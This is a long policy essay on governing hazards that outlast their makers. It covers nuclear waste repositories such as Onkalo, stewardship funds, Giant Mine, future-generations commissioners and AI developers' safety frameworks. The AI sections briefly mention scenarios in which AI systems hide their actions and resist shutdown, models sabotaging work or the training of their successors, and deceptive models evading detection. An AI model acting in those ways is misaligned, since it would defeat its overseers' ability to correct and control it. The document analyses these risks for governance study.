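The US Department of Energy promises less in its contracts for new reactors than in its older ones. Bowen and Ponangi calculate that it would not have to take any spent fuel from a typical new reactor until about 70 years after the reactor starts up. If it misses that deadline, it owes at most $5 million a year in 2008 prices, and it may owe nothing if Congress's inaction caused the delay. The old contracts cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which gives it at least some reason to find a site for the waste.

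Bowen and Ponangi understand why officials wanted to limit the government's liability. But the change also moves the deadline beyond the career of anyone who signs the contract, and the department doesn't seem to have explained it publicly. This looks like short-horizon bias, because officials know the fuel will need somewhere to go. The amount at stake could grow, since Trump wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

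### Onkalo

Finland began studying sites for burying spent nuclear fuel in the 1980s. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes how a 1994 law banned exports of the fuel, which led the country's two nuclear operators to set up a joint company, Posiva, to bury it in Finland. In 1999 Posiva chose Olkiluoto, an island that already had reactors, and the municipality of Eurajoki approved. Parliament ratified the plan in 2001, and Posiva started digging Onkalo, Finnish for "cave", in 2004.

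Posiva will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a copper shell 5 centimetres thick, lower them about 430 metres into rock that is 1.9 billion years old, and pack bentonite clay around them. The clay swells when wet, which closes gaps and slows the movement of water. If a canister leaks, the clay and the rock should still hold back most of the radioactive material.

The last stage of licensing took longer than planned. Posiva applied to operate the repository at the end of 2021. The government asked the nuclear regulator, STUK, for its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline three times. STUK explained in a December 2025 statement, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, that Posiva had switched to a different clay and still had to show how it would perform over tens of thousands of years. By August 2026 STUK was satisfied, according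 to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026).

Finland's government granted the licence for the Onkalo repository on 22 October 2026, the first in the world for a repository of this kind (OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes*). It allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of nuclear fuel in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva must finish its tests and get final approval from STUK, the nuclear regulator, before it can begin burying fuel, and it has not announced a start date (UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository*).

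The licence expires in 2070, but Posiva expects to keep working until the 2120s, so a future government will have to decide whether to let the work continue. When the work ends, Posiva will seal the tunnels and hand responsibility to the state. Until then it must submit a new safety assessment every ten years, according to Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*. Even sealed disposal therefore needs about a century of competent care.

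Finnish power companies have also paid in advance for managing the country's nuclear waste. OKDIARIO reports that a national fund held €3.0 billion at the end of 2025 for the remaining costs, including demolishing the country's existing nuclear plants.

Finland and the United States both collected money early, so funding alone cannot explain why only Finland has a repository. Eurajoki already had reactors and agreed to host the waste, whereas Nevada has no nuclear power stations and fought the project. In Finland the companies that produced the waste also had to bury it, while American companies handed the job to a government that could put it off. Finland is also a small country with two nuclear power stations and plenty of suitable rock, so we can't tell from one success how much each factor mattered.

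### Why people stop watching

Other hazards cannot be put in a deep repository. American nuclear weapons factories left behind polluted soil and groundwater that nobody knew how to clean up completely. In 2000, the Department of Energy expected that 109 of its 144 waste sites would never be fit for unrestricted use. It planned to rely on barriers, fences, land-use rules and monitoring at those sites for as long as the danger lasted.

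A National Research Council committee studied this plan and titled one of its findings "Institutional Controls Will Fail". It thought failures were likely, possibly in the near term. The committee told planners to assume that many barriers and stewardship measures would eventually fail, and that much of what scientists believed about the waste's behavior might be wrong.

One reason is what the committee called the atrophy of vigilance. Every safe year makes monitoring look more like a waste of money. Before the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, more than 8,000 tankers had passed through the port of Valdez without a catastrophe. By the time of the accident, a third mate was in control of the ship, and coast guard staff were not watching the radar they still had after earlier budget cuts. At a radioactive waste store near Niagara Falls, a plan for a larger protective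 cap would have removed 13 of the points where staff tested for leaks, so a leak would have spread further before anyone found it.

Laws offer limited protection because Congress can repeal them or not fund them. The committee also noticed that planners held institutions to a lower standard than geological barriers. Designers of a high-level waste repository had to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, but nobody had to estimate the chance that the agency monitoring a polluted site would lose its budget. The committee wanted such "institutional performance assessments", but acknowledged that no methods for making them existed.

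The National Research Council committee recommended overlapping safeguards, with several organisations watching the same site, and cleanup work that later generations could redo. It found that the arrangements that had worked better, over periods of up to a century, tended to have stable funding, public oversight and a use for the land that suited its condition, such as a nature reserve. The committee thought stewardship might work for a few hundred years, but perhaps not for problems lasting many thousands (National Research Council). In the quarter of a century since its report, the department's expected cleanup costs have kept growing. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says they have "ballooned" over the last several decades.

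### Arsenic under Yellowknife

Arsenic, unlike radioactive waste, does not become less dangerous with time. Giant Mine, on the edge of Yellowknife in northern Canada, produced gold from 1948 by roasting ore that contained arsenic. This released arsenic trioxide, a poisonous dust that dissolves in water. In the early years much of the dust escaped through the chimney, and in 1951 a young child from a nearby Dene community died of arsenic poisoning. The mine later captured more of the dust and blew it into underground chambers, where managers expected the frozen ground to contain it. About 237,000 tonnes are still there, and mining has thawed some of the ground.

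The mine's last major owner, Royal Oak Mines, collapsed in 1999 and left the arsenic to the federal government. The government plans to freeze the chambers and the rock around them using thermosyphons, sealed tubes in which carbon dioxide carries heat from the ground up to the cold winter air without a pump. In 2022 it estimated the cost at C$4.4 billion up to 2038, compared with roughly C$900 million a decade earlier. Somebody will have to treat the mine's water and check that the ground stays frozen for as long as the arsenic is there.

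Residents objected to a plan with no end. In 2013 the regional environmental review board approved freezing only as an interim measure lasting at most 100 years, with an independent review every 20 years. An independent oversight board now funds research into a permanent solution. The reviews give later generations regular chances to change the plan, although nothing can force people in the next century to obey the time limit.

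### Paying for ever

A fund that must pay out for ever can spend only its real return, which is what it earns after inflation. If the fund is F, the yearly cost is C and the real return is r, then F × r must equal C, so:

F = C / r

| Real return | Fund needed for £10 million a year | Part that pays for care after year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | £333 million | £17 million |
| 2% | £500 million | £69 million |
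| 1% | £1 billion | £370 million |

At a 3% return, a fund needs £333 million to pay £10 million a year for care forever. That is only £17 million more than it needs to pay for a century, because the extra money has 100 years to grow. But the trustees have to earn that return and prevent the money from being spent on anything else. If they earn 2%, the fund runs out in about 55 years. If the cost of care rises 1% a year faster than other prices, they need £500 million even at 3%.

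Ideally, the polluter should provide this money, but it may no longer exist when the bills are due. Suppose a mine earns £15 million a year for 15 years and then needs £10 million of care every year for ever. Its owner pays the £225 million to shareholders and closes the company. The shareholders have made a profit, even though the mine is a loss for society as a whole. At a 3% return, paying for the care would require a fund of £333 million on the day the mine closes. Even if the owner had saved all the earnings at that rate, it would have had only £279 million.

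Financial assurance is meant to prevent this by requiring a company to deposit cash or obtain a guarantee from a bank or insurer before the regulator lets work begin. The owner of our mine would then see that it was not worth opening. If a company fails partway through a worthwhile project, the regulator can use the money to finish the cleanup.

Financial assurance works only if the guarantee is independent of the company. Some American states let large coal companies guarantee their own cleanup costs. When three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of these guarantees were left in doubt. The regulator also has to set the right amount. A deposit based on the earlier cleanup estimate for Giant Mine would have covered about a fifth of the later estimate.

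### What kept the Dutch dikes standing

Much of the Netherlands would flood without dikes and pumps. Dutch water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century, have long managed this permanent hazard. Under the old system, each landowner had to maintain a stretch of dike, and inspectors fined those who neglected theirs. By custom, a farmer who could no longer do the work could plant his spade in the dike and give up his land to whoever took over the duty.

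The Netherlands now has 21 water boards. They hold elections and raise most of their money through their own taxes, so they do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for national funding. The taxpayers live behind the dikes and regularly see high water, which reminds them why they pay. A board that skipped repairs to save money would put its own voters at risk.

Even so, the system failed badly in 1953, when a storm broke through the dikes in the southwest and killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Engineers had warned for years that many of the dikes were too low, but war and reconstruction had taken priority. The state responded with a huge building programme and much stricter safety standards. The boards' long survival did not guarantee that they would prepare for rare storms. Nuclear waste is harder to prepare for, because a sound repository has no noticeable effects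 for thousands of years.

### How far AI resembles nuclear waste

Like nuclear waste, an AI model can outlast the company that made it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy after the company closes, and nobody can recall every copy. A regulator that waits for harm before asking who will pay may find, as Canada did, that the company is gone. This is one argument for making AI developers carry insurance or set money aside while they are still solvent. Developers could also become less vigilant over time, because it is easy to cut the budget of a safety team that has found nothing alarming for five years.

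However, AI is much harder to guard than waste because people can copy it. Inspectors can count waste canisters and notice if one is missing, but someone who steals a model leaves the original in place and can make many more copies. People also want to use AI every day, which gives them a reason to oppose locking it away. Few people oppose burying waste for that reason.

The danger from AI is also harder to predict. Physicists can calculate how fast spent fuel decays, and after about 100,000 years it is roughly as radioactive as natural uranium ore. An AI model could become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools, or less dangerous as defences improve. In the loss-of-control scenarios described earlier, AI systems also hide what they are doing and resist being shut down, which waste cannot do. A review every 20 years, as at Giant Mine, would be far too slow for AI.

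The biggest difference between nuclear waste and advanced AI is that engineers have a credible method for containing the waste. American scientists endorsed burial in 1957, and most of the argument since then has been over where to do it, who should pay and how to prove that a site is safe. Nobody has a comparable method for AI systems much more capable than people, so a regulator cannot work out how much containing them would cost each year or how large a fund it would need. Money set aside now could still pay for research and monitoring.

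Finland was also able to spend more than forty years on its repository because spent fuel can sit fairly safely in pools of water in the meantime. The nearest equivalent for a dangerous AI model is not to build it, or to keep it guarded and unreleased. Doing either for forty years would be very expensive for a developer with competitors.

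## Do bodies that speak for future generations change decisions?

Several countries have created public bodies or legal claims to protect people who cannot yet vote, but their powers differ widely. Finland has a parliamentary committee that gives advice. In Wales, public bodies have a legal duty to consider the long term, and a commissioner encourages them to meet it. Israel once had a commissioner who could delay bills. In Germany, people can ask the Constitutional Court to strike down a law that shifts too heavy a burden onto later years.

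All of these bodies have produced reports, hearings or rulings. Showing that they changed a government's decision is much harder, because ministers may have had other reasons for the same decision.

### Finland: advice

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs from different parties. Once in each four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also chooses its own subjects, commissions studies of new technology and advises other committees. It rarely handles bills, so it has few chances to amend or block them.

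In *Encouraging a Longer Time Horizon* (2020), Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee had little direct influence on legislation. Its main benefit may be that MPs from rival parties spend time on questions that won't be settled before the next election. Some of them later become ministers and might keep the habit, though that would be very hard to measure. The committee has lasted more than thirty years, perhaps partly because it threatens nobody. The Welsh commissioner, Derek Walker, has urged his parliament to set up a similar one, according to Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*.

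### Wales: a duty to consider

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 gives Welsh public bodies seven goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. Public bodies must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals, taking account of long-term needs and prevention. The Act also created the commissioner, whose strongest power is a formal review under section 20. A public body must take part in the review, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them.

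*Fit for the Future* (2026), a report on the Act by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that commissioners had used this power only twice. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, carried out both reviews and told the committee that threatening one had sometimes been enough. Reviews are expensive, and the office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Ministers set the office's budget, and a change in accounting rules now prevents the commissioner from saving up for a review.

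Campaigners told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Caer Smyth, a Cardiff University academic, thought courts could enforce some of its duties, but these are mostly about procedure. A judge might check that a council had considered the long term without assessing the quality of its decision.

People often connect the Act with the M4 relief road. The Welsh Government had planned to build 23 kilometres of new motorway south of Newport, across the wetlands of the Gwent Levels. The BBC (2019) put the cost at £1.4 billion. The inspector recommended building the road after a public inquiry that sat for 83 days, but Howe opposed it as "a short-term, 20th century solution". When the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road in June 2019, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) praised a "brave decision".

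In *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*, Drakeford (2019) gave two reasons for refusing the road and said that either was enough. His cabinet had decided in April that the road was unaffordable. He would also have refused it if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the harm to wildlife and the permanent damage to a historic landscape. He named the Act only once, in a list of legal duties, to say that refusing the road would not breach it. Howe's campaign may have influenced how he weighed the landscape, but the lack of money would have stopped the road anyway. Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that the affair had exposed fundamental differences between Howe and the government over what the Act meant.

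The broader evidence is also mixed. In 2025 the Auditor General, who heads Audit Wales, found that the Act had changed how some public bodies talk and plan, but that others had given it little or no explicit thought. He concluded that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar view a year later. Several of its witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to prove that any particular decision resulted from the Act. Smaller changes are easier to find. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), all 13 public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local services, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from only half before the Commissioner's 2025 report.

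In *Annex 1* (2026), the Welsh Government's reply to that report, ministers supported the commissioner's recommendation on restoring rivers but declined to promise long-term funding, because that "would bind future governments". They also put off deciding whether to evaluate the Act until after the May 2026 election. And they rejected the Auditor General's advice on encouraging preventive spending, partly because they wanted local bodies to stay free to manage their own budgets. Each of these is a respectable constitutional argument, and a minister who believes it is not showing short-horizon bias, but river restoration still has no guaranteed funding after the current term.

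### Israel: a power to delay

In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, created an internal Commission for Future Generations. A committee of Knesset members chose Shlomo Shoham, a judge, to lead it. Its areas of work included the environment, natural resources, science and the national budget. It could demand information from public bodies and give its opinion on bills. According to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that campaigns for such institutions, it could also propose its own bills.

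The commission's most important power was that Knesset committees had to give it a reasonable period to prepare its opinion before they went ahead with a bill. A few weeks' wait can kill a bill at the end of a parliamentary session, or push its sponsors to compromise. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, an entry in a directory of sustainability councils, reports the World Future Council's view that this power amounted to an informal veto.

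Shoham's term ended in 2006 and nobody replaced him. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), the minutes of a committee meeting that November, list a bill to abolish his post. The bill's two sponsors were Yariv Levin, who chaired the meeting, and Moshe Gafni, who attended it. The Knesset then removed the post from the law.

FDSD, a British charity concerned with democracy and sustainability, cites research that attributes the commission's abolition to its cost and to legislators' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One legislator complained that it didn't separate giving facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Politicians rarely resent a body they can ignore, so their annoyance is some evidence that the commission affected legislation, but it doesn't show whether the resulting laws were better for later generations.

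### Germany: a right enforceable in court

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. It set yearly limits up to 2030 and left later limits to a decision in 2025. A group of mostly young people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 2021.

The judges rejected the claim that the state was already failing in its duty to protect people from climate change. They accepted an argument about freedom instead:

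1. The constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, and parliament had adopted the temperature limits of the Paris Agreement, so Germany can emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide. The government's scientific advisers put this at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020.
2. The 2019 law allowed Germany to use nearly all of it by 2030, leaving less than 1 billion tonnes for all later years. Germany was then emitting about 0.7 billion tonnes a year.
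3. Almost everything people do, from driving to heating a home, still causes some emissions. A parliament with hardly any allowance left would have to restrict these activities severely, and as climate change got worse, the constitution would permit restrictions that would be excessive today.
4. Parliament had therefore already limited people's freedom after 2030. It needed to justify this now, share the burden fairly over time, and set out a path early enough for people to adapt.

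The judges held that parliament could not ignore the advisers' estimate just because it was uncertain. They also held that people not yet born have no individual constitutional rights. The complainants won because they were alive and could expect to live under the later restrictions. The ruling therefore mostly protects the future within the lifetimes of today's young people.

The court published its ruling at the end of April 2021 and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to correct the law. The cabinet agreed a stricter version within two weeks of the ruling's publication, and parliament passed it in June. It requires emissions cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and net zero by 2045, five years sooner than before. No other case described here shows such a quick and visible effect.

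The court's ruling was not the only reason the government tightened the law. The court had ordered parliament to plan for the years after 2030 and had left the 2030 target alone, yet the government raised that target too. An election was due in September, the Greens were doing well in the polls, and the European Union had already raised its own target for 2030. A later coalition loosened the law in 2024 by relaxing the yearly limits on individual sectors, such as transport.

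### Giving future people a seat at the table

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tested a cheaper approach, called future design, in which they ask some participants in a decision to speak for people not yet born.

For *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues put students into groups of three, each representing one generation. The first group chose whether to split 3,600 or 2,700 yen among its members. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, which then faced the same kind of choice. If five groups in a row took the larger sum, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000. If all five took the smaller sum, they would receive 13,500 yen in total.

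In groups of three, 28% chose the smaller, sustainable sum. When the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later generations, 60% of groups chose it. This is a large effect for a simple instruction, although 40% still chose the larger sum.

The effect may not carry over to real policy. The sustainable choice cost each student about 300 yen, less than $3, and everyone knew exactly how much harm the other choice would do. A cabinet deciding on AI rules faces much larger costs, lobbyists, an election and experts who disagree about whether the harm will happen. The effect also varies between places. When Saijo and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh, appointing a representative made little difference. Asking everyone to imagine being the next generation before choosing worked better.

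At least one trial has been closer to government. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan as though they were living there in 2060, then to negotiate priorities with residents who planned from the present. More than half of the agreed measures came from the people imagining 2060. But agreeing on priorities at a workshop is easier than paying for them, and the residents could not commit the town to a budget.

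### Promises at the UN and in the EU

The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take the interests of later generations into account and to plan further ahead. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives nobody a right to complain if a government breaks its promise. Governments noted the secretary-general's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations, and agreed to hold a high-level meeting in 2028 to review progress, though the declaration sets no targets that would make this easy.

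Glenn Micallef became the European Union's first commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness in December 2024. The European Commission scheduled a strategy for 2026, and in late 2025 it asked a panel of 150 randomly selected citizens for recommendations. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, describes intergenerational fairness as rising on the EU's agenda. A strategy only sets out what the Commission intends to do, and national governments and the European Parliament would still have to agree to any new law.

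### What they have done about AI

The Welsh commissioner has gone furthest. His strategy for 2023 to 2030 lists AI and digital technology as an area of focus, according to Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024). In 2025 he recommended a commission to examine how AI would affect public services, jobs and digital infrastructure. The Welsh Government answered "Not applicable", because it already had an AI advisory group and had helped write ethical guidelines for public bodies. The group may examine some of the same issues, but ministers avoided having to accept or reject the proposal.

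In November 2026 the commissioner asked the government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had issued national guidance. Stephen Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reported a poll for the commissioner in which 66% of people in Wales were worried about the centres' use of water, energy and other natural resources. The government replied that it was working on a planning policy, but did not promise a pause. On 2 December it announced that it was exploring another data centre, on a former opencast mine in the Dulais Valley. Shipton, in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, reported that ministers also took over the decision on a disputed data centre in Cardiff. Residents had campaigned against that centre, so the ministers' move was probably not due to the commissioner.

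Nearly all of his demands were about the effects of data centres on water, energy, land and local communities, effects that Welsh planning policy can address. He did not ask for protection against loss of control or lock-in, and acknowledged that Wales "cannot determine the global direction of AI".

Finland's committee took an early interest in AI, including it in surveys of radical technologies in the 2010s and questioning a language model at a hearing in 2021. In 2023, futures committees from several parliaments met in Uruguay to discuss AI and democracy. These activities informed MPs but placed no obligations on the companies that build AI. Israel's commission closed long before current AI systems existed, and governments at the UN dealt with AI mainly in a separate annex to the Pact.

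German judges could in principle extend their reasoning to AI, since a law that allowed lock-in would also restrict later people's freedom. But the climate ruling relied on a constitutional duty to protect the environment and on an emissions allowance that scientists could estimate in tonnes. Someone challenging an AI law would have neither, and would have to persuade judges of a danger that experts disagree about.

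### Who may speak for people not yet born?

An MP can claim to represent her voters because they chose her and can remove her. People born in 2150 did not choose the Welsh commissioner and cannot dismiss him. His defenders can point out that the law already appoints guardians for small children, who cannot choose a representative either. The comparison is imperfect because a judge can meet the child, and the child can complain once grown up.

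Future people will also disagree with one another. Drakeford considered an official assessment that found the M4 road would moderately help lone parents and people in deprived areas. Some of Newport's later residents might have preferred the road to the wetlands. A representative has a stronger case when she defends things that nearly everyone will need, such as safe water or the ability to change their government. Lock-in is therefore probably a better subject for such a body than most planning disputes.

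Critics also worry that these bodies move power from elected politicians to experts, as members of the Knesset complained. One answer is to limit the body to publishing evidence and asking questions that ministers must answer in public. Even the German court left parliament to choose the new targets. Experts influence the future in any case, and the lesser-known officials who recommend a discount rate may affect later generations more than any commissioner does.

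The most practical objection is that governments ignore weak bodies and abolish strong ones. Wales, Israel and Hungary fit this pattern. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations with considerable powers in 2008, then reduced the post to that of a deputy four years later. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, cited Israel to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful. But Israel's commission was also unpopular for its cost, and Hungary's new government was reorganising all its ombudsmen at the time, so power may not have been the only reason for either decision.

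Germany's court is much stronger than any of these bodies and has survived. The constitution establishes it, and it protects so many other rights that a government angry about one climate ruling could not easily abolish it. A new commissioner has no such protection. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee suggests having the Welsh parliament, instead of ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner, and considering whether the commissioner should be able to take public bodies to court. The change in funding may be more urgent, because a commissioner who depends on ministers for money would have to think carefully before suing them.

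## How far ahead do AI developers' safety plans look?

Developers of the most advanced AI models have mostly written their own rules, in safety frameworks that state which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

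### Thresholds and tests

A developer first names a capability that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold at which that capability would be too dangerous without extra protection, then tests each new model. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can no longer rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

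OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this method to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each area. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, according to the company's statement in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*.

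Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a post dated 7 August 2026, says the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical capabilities. The test results were then only a few days old. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had decided that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made the model harder to use for cyberattacks and said it would watch for signs that Astra had broken through its safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* notes that the threshold had been theoretical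 until then.

OpenAI had published its definition of Critical almost sixteen months earlier, but it had only days of warning that a model was about to meet that definition. Under a typical safety framework, the developer prepares for a level of capability without having to predict the year it will arrive, and how much warning it gets depends on its tests.

Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give warning of a dangerous capability while it was still a sixfold increase in effective training compute away. In a review of the first year, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush them. In practice, then,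 planning based on a threshold extends to the model now in training and perhaps its successor.

### The case for planning one model ahead

Early guesses about AI go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work on its own, and within a year the company had replaced them with what it considered better ones. Its current policy includes much less about future tests, because Anthropic thinks nobody can yet specify them in detail. Some safeguards also cannot be tested early; for example, researchers cannot learn much about catching a deceptive model from one too weak to deceive them.

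Some safeguards take longer to build than the warning time that tests provide. Suppose it takes three years to secure a model's weights against a hostile state, and the tests provide six months' warning. The developer has to begin two and a half years before any test shows the need. Otherwise it must stop for two and a half years or carry on without the protection.

Something like this may have happened to Anthropic in May 2025. The company revised its policy so that its next security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor, and insiders are extremely hard to defend against, but the timing suggests the model was ready before the security measures were.

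Tests can also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, instead of relying on that judgement alone.

Developers could use forecasts to decide when to start work on safeguards that take a long time to build. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to forecast catastrophic risks as well as track them. Even an imprecise forecast would help, because starting a three-year security project a year early does much less harm than starting it two years late. Anthropic has done some planning of this kind. By April 2026, it had launched "moonshot" security research projects to meet a goal it had set in advance. The projects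 aim to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers.

### Three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. In April 2026 the company added another type of threshold, the tracked capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has thresholds, but Anthropic now treats many of the corresponding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

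| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead? | Thresholds up to full automation of AI research, plus dated goals | High and Critical thresholds in three areas | Critical and tracked capability levels, with early-warning tests |
| What triggers a halt? | No fixed trigger that applies whatever rivals do | Critical capability without adequate safeguards | No broad release without an approved safety case |
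| Slow or society-wide harm? | Sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier; sudden shifts in the balance of power | Mass manipulation dropped in 2025; a separate document covers manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Who can change it? | The company | The company | The company |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that an internal Google DeepMind body must approve a safety case before the company releases a model broadly. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the company also applies some safeguards as part of its ordinary development, before a model reaches a critical level. This gives it more margin than if it waited for the test result.

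*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that eight of twelve company policies, including those of all three companies covered here, set conditions for halting development. Such conditions can be weak. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If the company decides for itself what counts as adequate, it can nearly always find a reason to continue.

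Developers' safety documents can leave gaps in their coverage of society-wide harms such as manipulation. OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service and by monitoring use. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the second document explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, so these requirements may have led the company to put more in writing.

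One clause in Anthropic's policy covers an unusually long-term risk, which is that AI systems might quietly sabotage work in a way that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For example, a model used inside an AI company might interfere with the training of its successors. The harm might come years after the sabotage, and Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage.

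The policy also touches on lock-in by a small group. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies have controls to stop their own staff, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on how they may use the models. These controls are among the recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

None of the three frameworks is well suited to addressing gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence even if every model passed every test. A developer would have to measure the combined effect of all models on jobs, taxes and elections over many years. Anthropic says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it studies other effects on society separately. This division is reasonable if the separate research can change decisions about models, but thresholds can do so only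 because someone wrote down in advance what would happen if a model reached them.

All three companies can rewrite their frameworks and often do. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between late February and early July 2026. Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest, finds it an improvement but calls the new section on governance thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, as Astra neared the Critical threshold. New monitoring added about 20% to its computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes so fast, but it makes any promise about 2030 hard to rely on.

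### Anthropic gives up its pledge

Until 2026, Anthropic had an unusually firm promise in place. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now has one list of what it expects to do regardless of others and another of what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It promises to follow the second list only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

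Anthropic argues that the danger AI poses to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic says that if one company paused development to work on safety while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Suppose a careful developer adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and two careless rivals add two points each, for a total of about 4.5. If the careful developer pauses and its customers and staff move to the rivals, the risk each one adds rises to 2.3 points, bringing the total to 4.6. But if the pause persuaded one rival to stop as well, and the other stayed at two points, the total would fall to two. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, which nobody has measured because no leading developer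 has stopped for long.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets goals for security, alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), safeguards and policy, and publicly grades itself against them. In a Risk Report, it assesses the danger from all its models together and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic said in its announcement, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, that it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Outside experts are to review some of them, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

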